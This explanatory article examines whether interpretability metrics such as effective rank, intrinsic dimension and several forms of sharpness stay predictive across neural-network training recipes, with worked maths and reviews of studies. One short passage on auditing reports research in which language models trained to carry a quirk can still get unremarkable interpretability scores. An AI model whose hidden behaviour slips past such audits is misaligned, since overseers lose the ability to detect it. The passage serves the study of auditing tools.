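# Whether interpretability metrics stay valid when neural networks are trained differently

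## What it means for a metric to transfer between training recipes

An interpretability metric is a number that researchers compute from a trained neural network's internals to draw conclusions about how the network behaves. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that performance in the smaller Pythia language models dropped at about the time when one such metric, effective rank, collapsed in the output layer. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link in 108 small models of another design, trained under varied settings. Some models with very low effective rank did well, and some with high effective rank did badly.

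Both cases used the same definition of effective rank, but the networks were trained differently. A metric *transfers* if its relation to the behaviour it is supposed to predict (the target behaviour) also holds under ways of training other than those in which the relation was found. Few metrics are introduced with evidence that they transfer. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) complained in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that most papers proposing generalization measures tested them on only a small set of models. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) made much the same complaint about metrics for image models in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*.

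### The parts of a recipe

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes for each input. Researchers can compute a weight-based metric from the saved weights alone, but an activation-based metric also depends on the inputs they choose.

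The training recipe is everything that determines how a network of a given architecture gets its weights:

- The *objective* is the quantity that training reduces, such as the error in predicting the next word or in naming the object in a picture.
- The *data pipeline* covers which examples go in, where they come from, and how people filter, alter or generate them.
- The *optimiser* is the rule that converts the measured error into a change to the weights.
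- *Hyperparameters* are settings that someone picks in advance. Batch size is the number of examples behind each update, learning rate scales the size of the update, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero as training goes on. The length of training belongs here too.
- *Stages* are separate rounds of training in sequence, for instance a long run on general text and then a short one on a narrow task.

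The recipe does not include architecture (how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they are connected), although many studies vary both. Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings, of which five belong to the recipe and two, depth and width, belong to the architecture.

### Effective rank

A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_Q are the stretch factors. The ordinary rank counts how many of them are not zero, so a direction with a stretch of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a stretch of 100. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed in 2007 to weigh them instead. Divide each singular value by their sum, take the entropy of the resulting shares, and exponentiate:

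$$\mathrm{erank}(A)=\exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{Q}p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_Q}$$

With singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. With (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 ≈ 0.940, and the effective rank is exp(0.940) ≈ 2.56. Both matrices have ordinary rank 4, but in the second, one direction accounts for 70% of the sum of the singular values. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal, and doesn't change when the matrix is multiplied by a non-zero constant.

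Studies compute effective rank in different ways, which matters when comparing their results. A wide matrix can reach a higher effective rank than a narrow one, so *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) divides by the width to compare layers of different sizes. The formula also works on any matrix, and studies choose different ones. Kulkarni and colleagues apply it to the weights that turn a language model's last hidden state into scores for each possible next word, while others apply it to a table of activations with one row per input. These are different metrics, though both are called effective rank, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

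### Intrinsic dimension

A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral sits in three-dimensional space, yet two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. Intrinsic dimension is that smaller number, and researchers estimate it for the cloud of points that a network's activations form. A popular estimator comes from Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and take the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the share of points with a ratio below μ is 1 − μ^(−d), where d is the dimension. In two dimensions half the points therefore have a ratio below 1.41, and in twenty dimensions half have one below 1.04. Ratios close to 1 are the signature of high dimension. The maximum-likelihood estimate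 from N points is

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

Facco and colleagues instead fit a line to the same distribution and estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet. The estimate tends to be too low when the true dimension is high.

### Rank correlation

To check a metric, researchers compute it on a set of networks (the model pool), measure the target behaviour of each, and ask whether the two orderings agree. They usually prefer rank correlation to the ordinary kind because it doesn't assume a straight-line relation. Spearman's coefficient compares each network's position in the two orderings. With n networks, no ties, and δᵢ for the difference between network i's two positions,

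$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's coefficient goes through all pairs of networks, and counts the C pairs that both orderings place the same way round and the D pairs that they place opposite ways:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose a metric ranks four networks 1, 2, 3, 4 and test accuracy ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. Then ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, while τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, with values near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A strong negative value is as useful as a strong positive one, as long as the sign stays the same when the recipe changes.

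### Four claims of rising strength

"This metric works across training recipes" can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

In the weakest sense of transfer, a pattern recurs, so networks trained with different recipes show the same curve. For example, estimated intrinsic dimension rises over a network's early layers and falls over its later ones, in both vision and language models. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found the same early rise in three language models from different developers, but proved that the true dimension can't be rising. Nearly every common type of layer can stretch the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor, and a map with that property can't raise the dimension of its input. Their measurements suggest that the estimate rises because activations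 move apart in the early layers. Distances to nearer and farther neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios shrink towards 1 and the estimator returns a larger number. A pattern can therefore recur in almost all networks even if the metric isn't measuring what its name suggests. Its recurrence also doesn't show that networks with higher or lower values behave differently.

A more useful claim is that, within each recipe, the metric correctly ranks networks that share the recipe or differ in one stated part of it. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) tested effective rank on 110 image models from five self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels. Within each method, the models varied in settings such as learning rate, weight decay and the weights inside the objective. Higher effective rank generally went with higher accuracy for a linear probe,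 a simple classifier trained on the network's frozen activations. There were exceptions. For one method, the run with the highest rank was not the best at telling car models apart, and the paper calls high rank necessary but not sufficient. It also advises comparing only runs of a single method, because other factors besides rank affect performance.

A stricter requirement is that a metric rank networks correctly *across* recipes. Suppose two recipes both yield accuracies from 70% to 80%, and effective rank orders the networks within each recipe perfectly. If effective ranks run from 10 to 20 under recipe A and from 40 to 50 under recipe B, the worst network from B still has a higher effective rank than the best from A. Arputharaj and colleagues found a similar pattern in 260 publicly available vision models, though they grouped the models by architecture, not recipe. On CIFAR-100, a standard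 set of small photographs, the Spearman correlation between effective rank and accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four architecture families but only 0.24 across all the models.

Intrinsic dimension tracked accuracy more consistently there. Lower values correlated with higher accuracy across the whole pool (−0.60 on CIFAR-100), among the supervised models (−0.56) and among the self-supervised ones (−0.69). On a scene-recognition task, the correlation across the pool was only −0.18, so even this result depends on the kind of task. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) provides a smaller example, in networks that judge quantities. Less overlap between the internal representations of competing quantities was associated with better judgements, both across architectures and across several training conditions of one architecture. But on one kind of conflicting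 cue, a network trained on noise scored 72.5% and the pretrained one 60.6%, even though the noise-trained network had much greater overlap. The cause is unclear. How much such an exception matters depends on the standard used. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) set a strict one, requiring a measure's association with test error to hold in every environment tried, and no measure met it.

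The most demanding claim is that one numerical threshold holds for all recipes. This requires a given value to mean the same thing under every recipe, whereas a ranking only requires the values to be in the right order. Agrawal and colleagues proposed such a threshold in 2022. The variances of a network's activations along their main directions, sorted from largest to smallest, often fall off roughly as a power law, i^(−α), and they proposed that an exponent α near 1 marks a good representation. Theory for linear networks gave the proposal some support, but it failed in Arputharaj and colleagues' pool of models. Among models with α below 1, accuracy tended to rise as α fell further, with correlations of −0.54 on CIFAR-100 and −0.35 on ImageNet. If an α of 1 were best, accuracy should have dropped instead. The failure may be partly because α itself changes with the range of directions used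 to fit the line.

### The recipe as a common cause

Why should a relation that is solid under one recipe fail under another? The main suspect is a simple causal structure, which Jiang and colleagues drew for measures of generalisation:

```
            training recipe
              /         \
             v           v
         metric  - -?- ->  target behaviour
```

The two solid arrows can produce a correlation without the dotted one. If a change of batch size both raises the metric and improves the behaviour, the two will rise together across the pool. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth. Across their pool, its Kendall coefficient would be 0.362, which is fairly high for a measure that reflects only depth. When they compared only networks that differed in a single setting, and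 averaged over the settings, its score fell to 0.11.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) found that more capable language models were also easier to read with one interpretability tool. It traced this to the training method, which affected both capability and readability, though it studied only 19 models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues faced a similar problem when they linked effective rank to how early the layers of Pythia models settle. The Pythia models share most of their recipe and differ mainly in size, so there was little chance to separate effective rank from everything else that comes with being small or late in training. The researchers said that their finding was correlational and might not carry over to other models.

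Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues that some of what researchers find in a finished network may be a side effect of training that plays no part in how the network works. Her example was a set of text classifiers that fell into clusters, with a model's cluster predicting how well it generalised. The models in one cluster might have been at an earlier stage of training. Saphra and her coauthors had to look at intermediate checkpoints to find out, and saw that some runs did get stuck while others moved on to the better cluster.

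Whether a metric transfers is a different question from whether it affects behaviour. A metric that only shares a cause with the behaviour will keep predicting it until a change of recipe moves one without the other. A metric that does affect behaviour can still rank networks badly, because the recipe also affects behaviour in ways that bypass the metric. Still, a causal link gives some reason to expect the relation to hold under an untried recipe.

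### Who needs a metric to transfer

A metric that ranks networks within a recipe is often enough for someone tuning their own training run, but not for someone choosing among pretrained models. Public repositories hold far more models than anyone can test on a new task, and the candidates come from different laboratories with different objectives and data. A metric that needs no labels would save a lot of work, but only if it ranks models correctly across recipes. Downloaded models also pose a practical problem. Garrido and colleagues computed effective rank on the output of a component that developers usually discard before release, so users have to compute it elsewhere in the network and hope that the relation still holds.

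Auditors are in a harder position because they may have only one model, from a developer whose recipe they neither control nor fully know, and no pool in which to rank it. To interpret its score, they need either a threshold that holds across recipes or comparison models trained in a sufficiently similar way. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that among language models trained to show the same quirk equally often, the scores of interpretability tools still varied widely with the training method. A model may therefore have the behaviour an auditor is looking for and still get an unremarkable score because of how it was trained.

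## Checking that the metric ignores changes that do not affect the network's output

The test of a metric that takes the least compute requires no new training. It consists of changing a trained network's weights so that the output stays the same for every input, which is called a *reparametrisation*, and computing the metric again. If the metric changes, it partly depends on how the weights encode the function, which doesn't affect the network's behaviour. This matters when using a metric across training recipes, because two recipes can produce the same function with different weights.

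Sharpness fails this test, and researchers have spent years trying to repair it. It measures how much the training loss (the error that training reduces) rises after a small change to the weights. The argument for it assumes that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted copy of the surface for the training data. A network in a wide valley should then keep a low loss on new data, while one in a narrow valley may not. Near a minimum, a small step δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Many definitions of sharpness therefore use either the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries), which tracks the average rise over random directions, or its largest eigenvalue, which tracks the rise in the worst direction.

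### Two weights, one function

The classic objection comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). The objection relies on the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so if you multiply the weights going into it by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10, the network computes exactly what it did before.

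Two weights are enough to see the problem. Let the network be w₂·max(0, w₁x), with a single training example whose input and target are both 1. For positive weights the loss is

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12\,(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss, and all of these points give the same output for every x. On that curve the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{tr}H=w_1^2+w_2^2$$

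The trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The determinant is zero at both points, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight also raises the loss more at (10, 0.1), by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.010 at (1, 1).

Dinh and colleagues proved the general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Scaling the first layer by α and the second by 1/α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can therefore be rescaled to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as large as you like without changing the network's output. An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below some threshold. That volume is infinite for every minimum with non-zero weights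 in both layers, so all these minima count as equally flat.

Whether a training run ends at a point like (10, 0.1) depends on the recipe. In this example, weight decay pushes down the trace, w₁² + w₂², so it moves the network along the curve towards (1, 1) while hardly changing its function. The learning rate also matters, because gradient descent with learning rate η can settle at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue is below about 2/η. This limit is 20 at η = 0.1, which rules out (10, 0.1), but 200 at η = 0.01, which doesn't. Two runs that differ in either setting can therefore end with very different sharpness and identical behaviour. This suggests that sharpness could still rank networks that share a recipe, if the recipe keeps their weights on a similar scale.

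### Adaptive sharpness

One repair is to put every network into a standard form before measuring it, for example by rebalancing its layers. Another is to change the definition. Kwon and colleagues took the second route in 2021 with *adaptive sharpness*, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its own size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, used an average-case and a worst-case version. Leaving out an average over batches of training data, these are

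$$S_{\text{avg}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\rho^2\operatorname{diag}(w^2))}\big[L(w+\delta)\big]-L(w)$$

$$S_{\max}(w)=\max_{\lVert \delta/|w|\rVert_p\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w)$$

Here ρ sets the size of the perturbation, and δ/|w| is computed separately for each weight. For small ρ, the average-case version is ρ²/2 times the sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ², a trace in which each diagonal entry is multiplied by the square of its weight. In the two-weight example, this sum is w₂²w₁² + w₁²w₂², which equals 1 + 1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 0.01 × 100 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 at (10, 0.1). Noise of 10% on each weight now raises the loss by 0.010 at both points.

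The general proof is a change of variable. Let c be a list of positive factors, one per weight, such that multiplying the weights by them never changes the loss, so L(v⊙c) = L(v) for every v, where ⊙ means weight-by-weight multiplication. In the example c is (10, 0.1). For the rescaled network,

$$S_{\max}(w\odot c)=\max_{\lVert \delta/(|w|\odot c)\rVert_p\le\rho}L(w\odot c+\delta)-L(w\odot c)$$

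Substituting δ = δ′⊙c cancels the factors of c in the constraint, which becomes ‖δ′/|w|‖ ≤ ρ. The perturbed loss becomes L((w+δ′)⊙c), which equals L(w+δ′) by assumption. The result is the definition of S_max(w). The same substitution works for the average-case version. Because the argument doesn't depend on the architecture, it covers any such rescaling, including those that normalisation layers allow in modern image networks and the rescaling of the query matrix against the key matrix in transformer attention. It holds only approximately for rescaling across the GELU, a smoothed ReLU that doesn't scale exactly.

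#### The scale of the logits

A classifier outputs one score per class, called a *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest score. Doubling all the logits leaves every prediction, and so the test error, unchanged. But it changes adaptive sharpness, because the usual cross-entropy loss also depends on how confident the predictions are. Take a two-class classifier with one weight w, whose loss on its only training example is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Its adaptive sharpness, measured here as the second derivative times w², is 0.42 at w = 2 and 0.0045 at w = 10. The larger weight makes the network look about 90 times flatter, though it classifies everything identically. Longer training can have the same effect, since widening the gap between logits keeps lowering the loss after the network has fitted every example.

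Andriushchenko and colleagues adopted a remedy from Tsuzuku and colleagues, which divides the K logits for each input by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde f_i(x)=\frac{f_i(x)}{\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(f_j(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2}}$$

Dividing the logits (4, 1, 1) by their standard deviation, 1.41, gives (2.83, 0.71, 0.71). Dividing the logits (8, 2, 2) by their standard deviation, 2.83, gives the same three numbers.

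#### Rotations inside attention

Transformers also allow output-preserving changes that are not rescalings. Each attention head compares a query with a key, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how a compensating matrix on the key side cancels an invertible matrix applied on the query side. Such a change can alter adaptive sharpness. Let the query weights be u and the key weights v, two numbers each, with loss ½(u·v − 1)². The adaptive trace is 2[(u₁v₁)² + (u₂v₂)²], which equals 2 at u = v = (1, 0). Rotating both by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71), leaves u·v at 1 but lowers the adaptive trace to 1. Ordinary sharpness, which changed greatly under rescaling, is 2 in both cases. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) refers to recent work arguing that transformers need a quotient construction, which treats all weight settings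 related by such a symmetry as a single point.

### Invariant sharpness still failed to predict test error

A metric can pass the rescaling test and still be unrelated to the network's behaviour. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness predicts how well networks perform on new data, and distinguished two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness and generalisation are highly correlated, so sharpness could be used to rank networks by how well they generalise. The weak one is only that the networks with the lowest sharpness generalise well. Choosing one of those would then be safe, though sharper networks might generalise well too.

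They compared only networks of the same architecture, measured on the same training points, and used Kendall's coefficient. Their main metric was worst-case adaptive sharpness, with and without normalised logits. The model pools came mostly from other researchers:

| Networks | What varied in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet (about 86 million weights each) | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth, fine-tuning learning rate | Correlation with test error near zero or negative |
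| 72 CLIP image models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, weight decay, label smoothing, augmentation | No useful prediction of ImageNet error; negative correlation on shifted data |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Random seed only | Correlation never above 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, mixup, sharpness-aware training | Strong within some groups of ResNets, weak or negative overall |

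The ImageNet transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, a range wide enough to test whether a metric could predict them. Sharpness with normalised logits instead split the networks into two clusters, according to whether training had used dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly switch off parts of the network. The clusters did not differ correspondingly in test error, so the metric reflected a training choice rather than performance. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the *highest* error.

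The training recipe is less likely to explain the BERT result, because these models differed only in random seed. They did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences. On trick questions where relying on shared words leads to wrong answers, their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%, and sharpness was no better at distinguishing the models there.

To check whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training were responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings (mixup blends pairs of training images), flatter networks generalised better. Across those groups, the correlations were weak and differed in sign (0.30 and −0.36). The small transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and without normalised logits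 the correlation was −0.68. Neither hypothesis held in any of the four settings.

Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate. Higher rates gave flatter networks, most clearly among networks trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings. A high learning rate often helps when training a ResNet from scratch, but when fine-tuning CLIP, it can overwrite robust features learned from a much larger dataset and so increase errors on sketches and other unusual images. Flatness therefore accompanies good performance in the first case and bad performance in the second, because the learning rate affects both flatness and performance, as in Jiang and colleagues' diagram.

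Even sharpness measures that are invariant to rescaling can disagree, as Andriushchenko and colleagues showed in a model simple enough to solve. The model is a linear predictor whose coefficients β are products of pairs of weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness reduces to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness to the largest absolute value. For β = (1, 0, 0, 0) and β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sums are 1 and 2, so the first predictor is flatter by the average-case measure. The largest values are 1 and 0.5, so the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which measure is appropriate depends on whether the true relation involves few inputs or many. Even with the appropriate measure, the correlation with test loss over 200 trained predictors was only about 0.8.

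Wen, Li and Ma (2023) reached a compatible conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Flatness provably implies good generalisation in some settings, but in others some of the flattest networks generalise badly, so the weak hypothesis does not hold in general. Training methods designed to reduce sharpness sometimes produced networks that generalised well even in those settings, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

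### Rényi sharpness

Two papers from late 2025 responded to these failures in quite different ways. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that earlier measures look at the wrong feature of the Hessian. What matters, in their view, is how unevenly its eigenvalues λᵢ are spread. Their measure takes the Hessian of a single layer, converts its eigenvalues to shares, and computes a negative entropy of order α:

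$$R_\alpha(H)=-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

As α approaches 1, this measure becomes minus the logarithm of the Hessian's effective rank, so a layer counts as flat if its curvature is spread over many directions. Multiplying the layer's weights by c divides every eigenvalue by c² but leaves each eigenvalue's share of the total the same, so the measure does not change. Zhang and colleagues call such invariance necessary but not sufficient.

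Rényi sharpness is also invariant to fewer rescalings than adaptive sharpness. In a ReLU network, weights can be rescaled by a different factor for each neuron, as well as by one factor for the whole layer, without changing the output. Suppose two hidden neurons each feed their own output, all the active weights are 1, and the Hessian for the incoming weights has eigenvalues (1, 1), giving an effective rank of 2. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the eigenvalues to (0.01, 1) and lowers the effective rank to 1.06. Rényi sharpness therefore goes up, even though the network still computes the same function.

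The tests covered ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimiser (SGD or Adam). They then ran the comparison in which adaptive sharpness had failed, adding versions of the ResNet-18 recipe with and without mixup and with and without RandAugment, a stronger form of augmentation, which gave four times as many networks. They report that Rényi sharpness still correlated strongly over the whole pool, and also on the 56 ImageNet transformers and 72 CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used.

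This is the best recent evidence that some form of sharpness transfers, but it concerns the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss), whereas the main 2023 results concerned test error. A network with a training loss of 0.6 and a test loss of 0.9 has a smaller gap than one with a training loss of 0.1 and a test loss of 0.5, but it does worse on new data.

The order α is a bigger worry, because someone using a new training recipe has no test results with which to choose it. Zhang and colleagues tried many values between 0.0001 and 3 and plotted the one with the highest correlation. They gave the competing measures a similar advantage by choosing the best ρ, so the comparison is fair. They also offer defaults of 0.5 and 1.5, which worked fairly consistently, and a rule for choosing between orders below and above 1 from the shape of the Hessian's spectrum. The rule agreed with the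 best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A convincing test of transfer would use that rule to fix α before looking at a new recipe.

The theory is only limited reassurance. Zhang and colleagues prove upper bounds on test loss that involve Rényi sharpness, and their proofs use the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. If this log-determinant drove generalisation, it should rise with the generalisation gap. When computed over all of a network's weights, however, it fell as the gap rose in all six of their image tasks, with correlations from −0.20 to −0.61.

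### Sharpness as a property of the function

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) doubt that flatter minima are better in general. They suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, which may be high for good or bad reasons. In a small experiment, they trained networks to separate points on two concentric circles. Networks trained on circles that were closer together were sharper, although every network classified all the test points correctly.

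Their larger experiments trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Each setting had ten seeds, and for a given seed the initial weights and the order of the data were the same under every recipe. The recipes added weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that reduces the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. One of the metrics was the Fisher–Rao norm, which multiplies weights by the gradient of the loss with respect to them, so that a rescaling cancels. For ResNet-18, the averages were:

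| Recipe | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Fisher–Rao norm | TinyImageNet accuracy | TinyImageNet Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.032 | 50.3% | 0.479 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 50.3% | 0.998 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 53.7% | 0.427 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.127 | 53.9% | 0.736 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 50.8% | 25.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 52.0% | 25.2 |

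On CIFAR-10, the sharper a network was, the more accurate it was, without exception, which is the opposite of the expected order. On TinyImageNet, where the networks started from pretrained weights, sharpness and accuracy had no clear relationship. Weight decay roughly doubled the norm on both datasets but did not change accuracy.

Some of the augmented networks' extra "sharpness" may just be unfinished fitting, which the experiment doesn't rule out. The Fisher–Rao norm is close to zero when a network has fitted its training examples with high confidence, because the gradients vanish. The baseline networks had fitted practically all of their training examples, while on TinyImageNet the augmented networks got only about 71% of the training images right (the test accuracy plus the reported gap). Comparing networks at equal training loss, or with normalised logits, would help to settle this.

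In 240 ResNet-18s with different batch sizes and learning rates, flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without regularisation, but there was no such relationship among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Whatever the cause, Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that pooling networks risks Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. They did not compare optimisers systematically or test Rényi sharpness, so their results don't refute Zhang and colleagues. Both papers also rely mainly on image classifiers far smaller than current language models.

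### Rotating a language model's hidden state

For language models, the most useful function-preserving change is a rotation. A transformer passes a vector called the hidden state from layer to layer. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides this vector by its root-mean-square size, and a rotation does not change that size. Rotating every hidden state and adjusting the neighbouring weight matrices to compensate therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so the rotation must leave that average unchanged too.

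Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, ran this test on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights. The metric was the number of components that parallel analysis finds in the hidden states. Parallel analysis makes a copy of the data with each coordinate's values shuffled into random order, then keeps the leading main directions of the original data that have more variance than the corresponding directions of the copy.

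Shuffling destroys correlations between coordinates, and which correlations exist depends on the axes. Suppose all the variance, 4 units, lies along one line. If that line is the first axis, the largest variance in any direction is still 4 after shuffling, so the method finds no components. If we rotate the axes by 45°, each coordinate has a variance of 2. With enough data, the largest variance is then about 2 in the shuffled copy but still 4 in the real data, so the method finds one component.

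Karasan applied five rotations to each model. The generated tokens did not change, and the log-probabilities of the answers changed by less than 0.0001. Yet in the median comparison, the component count changed for 79% of the texts, typically by 2 from around 39. Karasan also used the components to decide whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and rotation reversed 26% of those decisions in the median comparison. Because parallel analysis is random, some of these changes could have been noise, so Karasan reran it with new seeds and no rotation. None of 1,200 decisions changed. Two alternative scores, built only from inner products between hidden states, changed by less than one part in ten million under rotation and separated the texts about as well.

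The procedure, which works for almost any metric, is to confirm that the outputs match, recompute the metric, and compare its change with the change that a new random seed produces.

### What the three metrics ignore

Effective rank passes the rotation test because rotating a matrix doesn't change its singular values. It also passes when a whole layer is multiplied by one factor, but it fails when neurons are multiplied by different factors. For example, two uncorrelated neurons with equally large activations have an effective rank of 2, and multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 lowers it to 1.36.

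This can happen in real language models. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and folding those gains into the next matrix does not change the output. The effective rank of the output matrix, which Kulkarni and colleagues use, may therefore depend on whether the last normalisation layer's gains have been folded in. Anyone comparing models from different laboratories should treat the gains the same way in all of them.

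The nearest-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension depends only on ratios of distances. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor leaves these ratios, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. Scaling each neuron by a different factor stretches the cloud of points unevenly, which can change which points are nearest neighbours and so alter the estimate, even though the true dimension stays the same.

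A wider network normally computes a different function, but copying every neuron in a layer and halving the outgoing weights widens the layer without changing the network's output. In the two-weight example at (1, 1), this raises ordinary sharpness from 2 to 2.5 and lowers adaptive sharpness from 2 to 1. It multiplies every singular value of the activations by √2, so effective rank does not change. Effective rank divided by width, which Diehl Martinez and colleagues use, would fall by half.

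In the table, "same" means the change cannot affect the metric's value. The rotation column applies only where the architecture permits rotations, which excludes the neurons of a ReLU layer. The Rényi sharpness entries for rescaling and copying neurons assume a ReLU network.

| Metric | One factor per layer | One factor per neuron | Reordering neurons | Rotating activations | Copying every neuron |
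|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (Hessian trace or largest eigenvalue) | changes | changes | same | same | changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Rényi sharpness of one layer | same | changes | same | same | same |
| Effective rank | same | changes | same | same | same, unless divided by width |
| Intrinsic dimension (nearest-neighbour estimate) | same | can change | same | same | same |

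## Building the model pool and scoring the metric

A metric can look useful or misleading depending on which networks researchers put in the pool and how they score the metric. Two invented pools illustrate this. Each contains eight networks, four trained with recipe A and four with recipe B, and the metric takes the values 1 to 8 in each.

| Invented data | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Metric (both pools) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
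| Accuracy in pool 1 (%) | 80, 81, 82, 83 | 70, 71, 72, 73 |
| Accuracy in pool 2 (%) | 71, 73, 70, 72 | 81, 83, 80, 82 |

In pool 1, accuracy rises with the metric under each recipe, so both *within-recipe correlations* (Spearman's) are +1. The *pooled correlation*, over all eight networks, is negative because B's networks have higher metric values and lower accuracies than A's. Each network's rank by metric differs from its rank by accuracy by four, so the squared differences add up to 128 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 128)/504 = −0.52. Anyone who relied on the pooled correlation to choose a network within one recipe would pick the one with the lowest metric value, which is also the least accurate.

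In pool 2, the metric does not help identify the best network among A's networks or among B's. Within each recipe, the networks' positions in the two rankings differ by 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the squared differences add up to 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. The pooled correlation is still 1 − 120/504 = +0.76, because B's networks are higher on both measures. Using the recipe alone, by scoring every A network 0 and every B network 1, gives a higher correlation of 0.87 if tied networks share their average position.

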